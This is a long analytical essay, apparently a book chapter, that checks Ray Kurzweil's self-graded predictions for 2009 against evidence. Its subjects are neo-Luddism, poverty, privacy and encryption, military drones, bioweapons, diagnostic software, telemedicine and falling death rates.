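Kurzweil's forecasts about public attitudes depend on his economic forecast. He predicted that a neo-Luddite movement, his name for organised opposition to new technology, would grow as the "skill ladder" rose, meaning that good jobs demanded ever more skill. He expected the prosperity that technology created to limit the movement's influence. He thought that affluence and public assistance would keep the people left behind from becoming a political force.

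The financial crisis tested this reasoning. If prosperity was holding the movement back, opposition to technology should have gained strength when one worker in ten was unemployed. Some writers did take up the Luddites' case. The Economist's *Difference Engine* (2011) attributed part of America's unemployment to too much technological progress. In the World Economic Forum's *Death to machines?* (2014), the economist Robert Skidelsky recalled the Luddites' argument that cheap machines would lower wages, so people would buy less. He thought the spread of automation should be a cause for hope, but that modern societies had no way to turn redundancy into leisure.

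These were essays, however, and no mass movement followed. The big American protests of those years were against government spending and the banks. Kurzweil's main evidence for a growing movement is European opposition to genetically modified crops, which had begun before his book came out and had little to do with the skill ladder. He was right that neo-Luddites would have little influence in 2009, but prosperity was probably not the reason, since the economy was in the middle of a slump.

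Prosperity did not stop the original Luddites either. They began breaking textile machines in 1811, when trade was poor and bread was expensive. The British government sent thousands of troops, made machine-breaking punishable by death and hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

Unease about technology has since grown in better economic times, with unemployment a little over 4% in 2025. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, when only 10% were more excited than concerned. There has also been some organised opposition. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They were skilled professionals, whereas Kurzweil expected less skilled workers to lose out.

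### Job training and the underclass

Kurzweil predicted that the neo-Luddites would have one success, establishing continuing education as "a primary right associated with employment". He grades this partially correct, citing a survey in which 63% of human-resources professionals said their companies helped employees pay for undergraduate courses. But employers can withdraw such a benefit, and he names no movement that won it. France came closer to the prediction with a 2004 law that entitled employees to 20 hours of training a year, on terms negotiated by unions and employers.

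Kurzweil was right about the importance of skill. Among Americans aged 25 and over, unemployment in 2009 averaged 4.6% for people with a university degree and 14.6% for those who had not finished high school.

Kurzweil also predicted continuing concern about an "underclass" whose size "appears to be stable". To show that this was correct, he compares average poverty rates of 13.75% in the 1990s and 12.52% in the 2000s. These averages hide the rise within the forecast period. Poverty fell during the 1990s to 11.9% in 1999, then rose to 14.3% by 2009, and the number of people in poverty grew by more than ten million over those ten years. He correctly notes that 14.3% is slightly below the average for 1990 to 1994, but those were also years of recession and slow recovery.

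His income figures have the same weakness. The upper income limit for the poorest fifth of households was $20,453 in 2009, which was slightly above its 1990s average but below the 1999 limit of about $22,000, adjusted for inflation.

The poverty rate is an imperfect measure of an underclass, which usually means people who stay poor for years. Many of those who became poor in 2009 had just lost a job and later found another. The rate has moved between roughly 10% and 15% since the late 1960s, and it had fallen back to 10.6% by 2024. "Stable" was wrong for 2009 but is a fair description of the past several decades, though that forecast didn't require a theory of technology.

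Kurzweil cites a 39% fall in violent crime between 2000 and 2009 as evidence that the underclass was "politically neutralized". Crime is a poor measure of political influence, since poor people can vote, organise and protest. He could have said more about public assistance. About 33 million Americans received food stamps in 2009, nearly twice as many as in 2000. But assistance expanded because affluence had failed, whereas he had expected the two to work together.

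### Privacy and encryption

Kurzweil's forecast that electronic communication would leave "a highly detailed trail of every person's every move" was one of the best in the chapter. Malte Spitz, a German politician, obtained the records his telephone company kept on him from August 2009 to February 2010. They contained more than 35,000 entries, enough for the newspaper *Die Zeit* to map his movements. Few people in 1999 carried a device that could have produced such a record.

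Kurzweil was less successful in predicting how much people would care about privacy. He wrote that it would be "a primary political issue" by 2009, and cites as evidence the outcry over Google Buzz, a social network that exposed the names of users' frequent email contacts, and disputes over Facebook. These show that privacy was an issue, but when the Pew Research Center asked Americans in January 2009 to rate twenty priorities for the government, 85% gave top priority to the economy, and privacy was not on the list. Privacy became much more prominent after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. The European Union's main privacy law took effect in 2018.

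The chapter says that government access to personal files "has resulted in the popularity of unbreakable encryption technologies". Kurzweil grades this correct, citing a 2008 survey in which 71% of companies encrypted some of the data they sent and 53% some of the data they stored. Ordinary people had much less protection, since most web traffic in 2009 was unencrypted and Gmail did not encrypt its connections by default until January 2010.

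The change came several years later, partly for the reason Kurzweil had given. Snowden's disclosures pushed technology companies to encrypt far more of their traffic. In 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users, most of whom never chose it. This encryption prevents even the company from reading messages. Elsewhere in the chapter, Kurzweil expected governments to hold keys to everyday communication, with only some people adding a stronger layer of their own. Instead, the stronger encryption became the default, and governments are still arguing with companies over access.

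## Warfare and medicine

In both war and medicine, trained people spend much of their time looking at things and judging what they mean. Kurzweil expected machines to take over a large part of that work by 2009. He predicted that intelligent aircraft would dominate the fighting and that software would help make almost every diagnosis. He later marked none of his 18 predictions on the two subjects wrong.

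### Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 "humans are generally far removed from the scene of battle" and that "warfare is dominated by unmanned intelligent airborne devices." He grades the first forecast essentially correct and the second correct. These grades are hard to reconcile, because if unmanned aircraft had dominated warfare, most soldiers would have been far from the fighting.

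His main evidence is the growth of the American drone fleet, from 167 aircraft in 2001 to about 5,500 in 2009. Only 223 of these were Predators and Reapers, the large models that carry missiles. Most of the rest were small planes that soldiers launched by hand to scout the area nearby. Ross and Woods (2012), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, quote an Army spokesman as saying that "well less than 100" of the Army's thousands of drones were armed.

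"Dominated" is vague, but the share of air attacks that drones carried out is a reasonable test. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013) gives the number of bombs and missiles that US Air Force drones released in Afghanistan, and U.S. Air Forces Central Command's *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2008-2013 Airpower Statistics* (2013) gives the totals for all coalition aircraft.

| Year | Weapons from US Air Force drones | Weapons from all coalition aircraft | Drones' share |
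|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 257 | 4,147 | 6% |
| 2010 | 279 | 5,100 | 5% |
| 2011 | 294 | 5,411 | 5% |
| 2012 | 506 | 4,084 | 12% |

Ross and Woods count attacks instead of weapons and include British drones, which raises drones' share for 2009 to 11%. In Iraq, American drones made only four attacks that year. On either count, crewed aircraft did the large majority of the bombing.

Drones mattered much more for surveillance. Kurzweil cites a *New York Times* report from March 2009 that Predators and Reapers were flying 34 patrols a day over the two countries and sending back 16,000 hours of video a month. In 2009 the CIA also carried out 55 drone strikes in Pakistan, where the United States had no army in the field. His forecast describes the Pakistan campaign well, but that campaign was far smaller than either war.

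American troop numbers rose along with the number of drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Troop Levels in the Afghan and Iraq Wars, FY2001-FY2012* gives an average of 5,200 troops in the 2002 fiscal year and an estimated 186,300 in 2009. More than 100,000 others supported the wars from ships and neighbouring countries. In Afghanistan alone, the number grew from 52,300 in March 2009 to 69,000 in December, according to the service's *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2015).

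Many of these troops were close to the fighting. Enemy action killed 191 Americans and wounded about 1,450 in the two wars between 18 February and 1 September 2009, judging by the difference between two editions of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Iraqi Freedom (OIF) U.S. Casualty Status* (2009). By the later date, the department had counted 5,144 American deaths since the wars began, including accidents. Kurzweil argues that American tanks, too, are "typically tens or hundreds of miles away from their targets", but the gun on an Abrams tank has an effective range of about two and a half miles, and tank crews in Iraq often fought in city streets.

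The large drones were also not "intelligent" in the sense a reader in 1999 would have expected. Scientific American's *The Drone Wars* notes that the Air Force calls them "remotely piloted aircraft", and the name is accurate. A pilot and a sensor operator, often in Nevada, controlled each Predator or Reaper over a satellite link. Some drones could fly a planned route and land on their own, but people watched the video and decided whether to fire.

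### Small flying weapons and the war in Ukraine

Kurzweil predicted that many of the flying weapons would be "the size of small birds, or smaller", and grades this essentially correct. His main example is the Raven-B, a hand-launched plane that weighs 4.2 pounds and has a wingspan of 4.5 feet. That is about the wingspan of a raven, which is not a small bird, and the plane carried cameras, not explosives. His closest match in size was a Pentagon research project for an aircraft under 15 centimetres long and 20 grams in weight. Its developers flew a prototype shaped like a hummingbird in 2011, but the armed forces never adopted it. He also cites the Switchblade, a small drone that flies into its target and explodes. American troops first used it in Afghanistan in 2012.

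Large drones soon took a bigger share of the bombing in Afghanistan. They fired 23% of the missiles in January 2013, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Erased US data shows 1 in 4 missiles in Afghan airstrikes* (2013). The Air Force then removed the drone figures from its website, saying they "disproportionately focused" on drone strikes. In 2015 drones fired more weapons there than conventional warplanes for the first time, according to The Japan Times' *Afghan drone war data show unmanned flights dominate air campaign* (2016). Democracy Now!'s *Air Force Increasingly Relying on Drones in Afghanistan* gives their share as 56%, or 530 bombs and missiles. That number was about twice the 2009 figure, but the drones' share grew roughly ninefold, mainly because crewed aircraft dropped far fewer bombs as the United States withdrew.

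The war in Ukraine has come much closer to the forecast. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies have made heavy use of quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars. Many are about a foot across, closer in size to a crow than a sparrow. A pilot wearing video goggles steers the drone into a vehicle or a soldier, and its explosive charge goes off. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine was damaging or destroying. Unmanned aircraft came to dominate that front about fifteen years later than Kurzweil predicted.

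Infantry still hold the trenches in Ukraine, however, and drone pilots usually work only a few miles behind the infantry, where enemy drones search for them. The war had killed or wounded more than a million soldiers by 2025. Kurzweil expected drones to take people away from the battle, but in Ukraine they have mostly made a wide strip of ground more dangerous. Most drones also still need a human pilot, although some can lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres alone if jamming cuts the radio link.

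Newer American programmes aim to make drones more independent. The Air Force is developing jet-powered drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that designs from Anduril and General Atomics have passed their critical reviews. Prototypes of both flew in 2025. That December, the Pentagon launched a programme to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones.

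### Wars between nations and engineered germs

Kurzweil was right that "military conflicts between nations are rare" in 2009. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, recorded 36 armed conflicts that year, none between two states. But such wars were already rare when he wrote the book. He was less accurate in saying that most conflicts would be between nations and "smaller bands of terrorists". Most were civil wars, in which rebels could number in the thousands and hold territory. His essay puts the worldwide rate of terrorist attacks in 2009 at one every 19 days, or about 19 that year. The American government counted about 11,000, so his figure can only cover a narrow class of major attacks.

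This forecast has held up less well than the one about drones. Besides the war in Ukraine, 2025 saw fighting between India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and Thailand and Cambodia. Civil wars are still far more common than wars between nations, but calling the latter "rare" is harder to defend now than it was in 2009. Kurzweil's explanation has also weakened. He credited economic integration, common culture and a wave of democratisation, which he linked to the rise of the web, but Russia and Ukraine had close economic and cultural ties before they went to war.

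Kurzweil also marks as correct his prediction that "the greatest threat to national security comes from bioengineered weapons". He cites President Obama's 2009 strategy against biological threats, which shows that the government took the danger seriously but not that it considered it the greatest threat. He also cites Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of 85 experts, but the answer he quotes concerns nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together. Earlier in the same essay, he quotes the White House calling nuclear material in the hands of terrorists "an unprecedented threat". In February 2009 the director of national intelligence told Congress that the country's main near-term security concern was the economic crisis.

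Kurzweil grades his forecast that computer security would be the Defense Department's "primary focus" as essentially correct. He quotes a deputy secretary who called protecting networks "a defense priority". But the department requested $141 billion for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009, and it was spending only a few billion a year on cybersecurity. His forecast that the United States would remain the dominant military power was right, though few people in 1999 expected anything else.

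### Software that reads scans and heart traces

Kurzweil expected doctors to make judgements jointly with expert systems based on pattern recognition. To analyse a heart trace, such a program finds each beat, measures the height, width and spacing of the waves, and compares them with the patterns typical of known disorders. It then suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to confirm. To analyse a scan, it measures features such as brightness, texture and edge shape in each small region, scores how closely the region resembles diseased tissue in earlier images, and marks the highest-scoring regions. Newer systems learn which features to use.

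Kurzweil's more modest forecast about these systems was that computers would be "routinely used to interpret imaging data and other diagnostic procedures", which he grades correct. This needed less foresight than it might seem, because machines that printed a suggested reading of a heart trace were already common in the 1990s. His bolder forecast was that diagnosis "almost always involves collaboration" between a doctor and such a system. He grades this only partially correct, because hospitals had found the systems hard to fit into their work. That grade may be generous, since most diagnoses in 2009, from sore throats to depression, involved no such software.

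Mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, are a good test of the modest forecast, although Kurzweil does not mention them in discussing it. In 1998, American regulators approved software for reading them. A radiologist first examined the image unaided, then looked at the spots the software had marked and decided whether any needed further tests. Medicare began paying more for this in 2002. The software's share of Medicare screening mammograms rose from 3.5% in 2001 to 79.7% in 2009, according to The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis*. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) gives a share of 74% for 2008, and 50% for diagnostic mammograms, which doctors usually order when there is already a sign of a problem.

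The technology was therefore in wide use, as Kurzweil had predicted, but it did not make radiologists more accurate. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of 222,135 women at 43 sites between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the sites adopted the software in that period. At those seven, the share of healthy women who were correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Among women whose mammograms looked suspicious, the share who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%.

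Those radiologists were new to the software, so their results might have improved with practice. But the software made no clear difference in the following years either, when American clinics were switching from film to digital images. Across 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. False alarms were about equally common. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

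The software led doctors to find more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth that has not spread and may never become dangerous. The ASCO Post reports that the software accounted for about one in nine of these diagnoses among Medicare patients in 2009, and for one in 14 biopsies. Some of these patients probably benefited from early treatment, but others had surgery they did not need.

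### AI and diagnosis since 2009

Modern AI has done better on the same task. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a system first scored each mammogram for risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group, with 44% less reading and almost no increase in false alarms. In the final results, published in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer that appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the ordinary group. This suggests that the extra cancers found with AI were not all harmless, though the difference could be due to chance.

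A 2025 study in Nairobi tested software closer to Kurzweil's forecast, because it covered every kind of complaint. Penda Health, a chain of clinics, and OpenAI gave some clinicians a language model that checked their notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Outside doctors reviewed a sample of records from almost 40,000 visits and judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Their patients did not report significantly better health afterwards.

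Doctors have taken up AI quickly, but mostly for work other than diagnosis. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of physicians using it rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Notes, billing and other documents were the most common uses, and only 12% used it to help with diagnosis. Kurzweil's prediction that diagnosis would "almost always" involve AI was therefore still wrong in 2024, fifteen years after the predicted date.

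Kurzweil also predicted that doctors would routinely consult "knowledge-based systems", generally by talking to them, for guidance and the latest research. He grades this partially correct and cites PubMed, an index of medical papers that a doctor must search and read. OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions from medical journals, is a better match. Its maker said in 2025 that more than 40% of American physicians used it daily, though mainly by typing.

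### Telemedicine, training and digital records

Kurzweil predicted that telemedicine would be "widely used" and that doctors would examine patients from a distance by sight, sound and touch. He grades this prediction correct, citing professional associations, video equipment from Cisco and Polycom, and phone apps. He also counts two health professionals discussing a case by telephone, although doctors had been doing this for most of the 20th century. Some of his forecast came true in places such as Alaska, where health aides in remote villages were already sending images and heart traces to distant doctors. But rural Medicare patients had only about 108,000 telemedicine visits in 2013, four years after the predicted date, and remote examination by touch is still experimental.

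The main obstacle to telemedicine was payment. Medicare usually covered a video visit only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to an approved clinic. It lifted these limits when the pandemic began, and by April 2020 more than 40% of its patients' primary care visits took place remotely. Use has since fallen but is still far above its pre-pandemic level.

Kurzweil also marks as correct the forecast that doctors would "routinely train" in virtual reality with a sense of touch. Such simulators existed, especially for keyhole surgery, but he doesn't say how many doctors trained on them. The most impressive figure he cites is that 86% of American prostate operations in 2009 used a robot, but those were real operations, not training. At about that time, the American Board of Surgery began requiring a test of keyhole skills that used real instruments inside a plastic box rather than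 virtual reality.

The forecast about medical records reads, "Lifetime patient records are maintained in computer databases." Kurzweil cites a 2008 government survey in which 38.4% of office-based physicians used a full or partial electronic system. Only 20.4% had one that met the survey's minimum standard, which included ordering prescriptions and tests and viewing results. He grades the forecast correct because "the prediction does not say that this is common or ubiquitous." But some hospitals had kept records on computers since the 1970s, so on that reading the forecast was already true when he made it. A reader in 1999 would have taken it to describe ordinary patients. Even in practices with electronic systems, few patients had a lifetime record, because each practice usually kept its own records.

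As with telemedicine, money led doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records. In 2009 Congress set aside tens of billions of dollars to reward them for doing so. By 2021, 88% of office-based physicians had electronic records, although records from different providers are still often hard to combine. Two of the services Kurzweil named for people who wanted to keep their own records, Google Health and Microsoft HealthVault, closed in 2012 and 2019 for lack of users.

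Kurzweil was right that the privacy of these records would become "a major issue". He cites the 2006 theft of data on 26 million American veterans and protests by German doctors against central storage. The danger has grown as records have moved online. In 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical bills, and took data on about 190 million people.

### Falling death rates

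Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 "bioengineered treatments" would have lowered the toll of cancer, heart disease and other illnesses. He supports his grade of "correct" by showing that deaths from heart disease fell from 259.9 per 100,000 Americans in 1999 to 211.0 in 2006 (19%), and deaths from cancer from 200.7 in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007 (11%). The heart disease figures understate the improvement because, unlike the cancer figures, they do not allow for the ageing of the population.

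The toll did fall, but bioengineering contributed little. Researchers led by Earl Ford of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributed about 47% of the drop in coronary heart disease deaths between 1980 and 2000 to medical treatment and 44% to changes in risk factors, such as lower cholesterol, lower blood pressure and less smoking. The treatments were mostly surgery and ordinary drugs, such as aspirin and beta blockers. Kurzweil credits medicines for cholesterol and blood pressure and says that "some" are early examples of bioengineering, but the leading ones are conventional chemicals. One exception is a clot-dissolving protein, made by genetically engineered cells, that doctors have given to heart attack patients since 1987.

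The decline in smoking, which had been reducing lung cancer deaths among men since about 1990, was probably the largest single cause of the fall in cancer deaths. Screening and conventional treatment also helped. Seven research teams that modelled the fall in American breast cancer deaths up to 2000 credited screening with between 28% and 65% of it, and drugs such as tamoxifen and chemotherapy with the rest. Herceptin, a genetically engineered antibody, went on sale in 1998, but until 2006 regulators had approved it only for breast cancer that had already spread. Kurzweil concedes that the effects of the new gene-based drugs would show up only in statistics after 2007, so his cancer figures provide almost no evidence about the forecast. "Partially correct" would be a fairer rating, since a few such treatments were saving lives by 2009.

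Kurzweil also cites a gene therapy from United Therapeutics, whose board he sat on, as evidence that medicine was becoming an information technology. He writes that it "has cured pulmonary hypertension", a fatal lung disease, but says in the same sentence that it is still in human trials. The therapy never became an approved treatment.

Engineered drugs have contributed much more since then. Antibodies that help the immune system attack tumours have cut deaths from melanoma since 2011, and newer drugs have sped up the fall in lung cancer deaths. In the closing dialogue with Molly, Kurzweil declined to forecast an end to most forms of cancer. Cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year.
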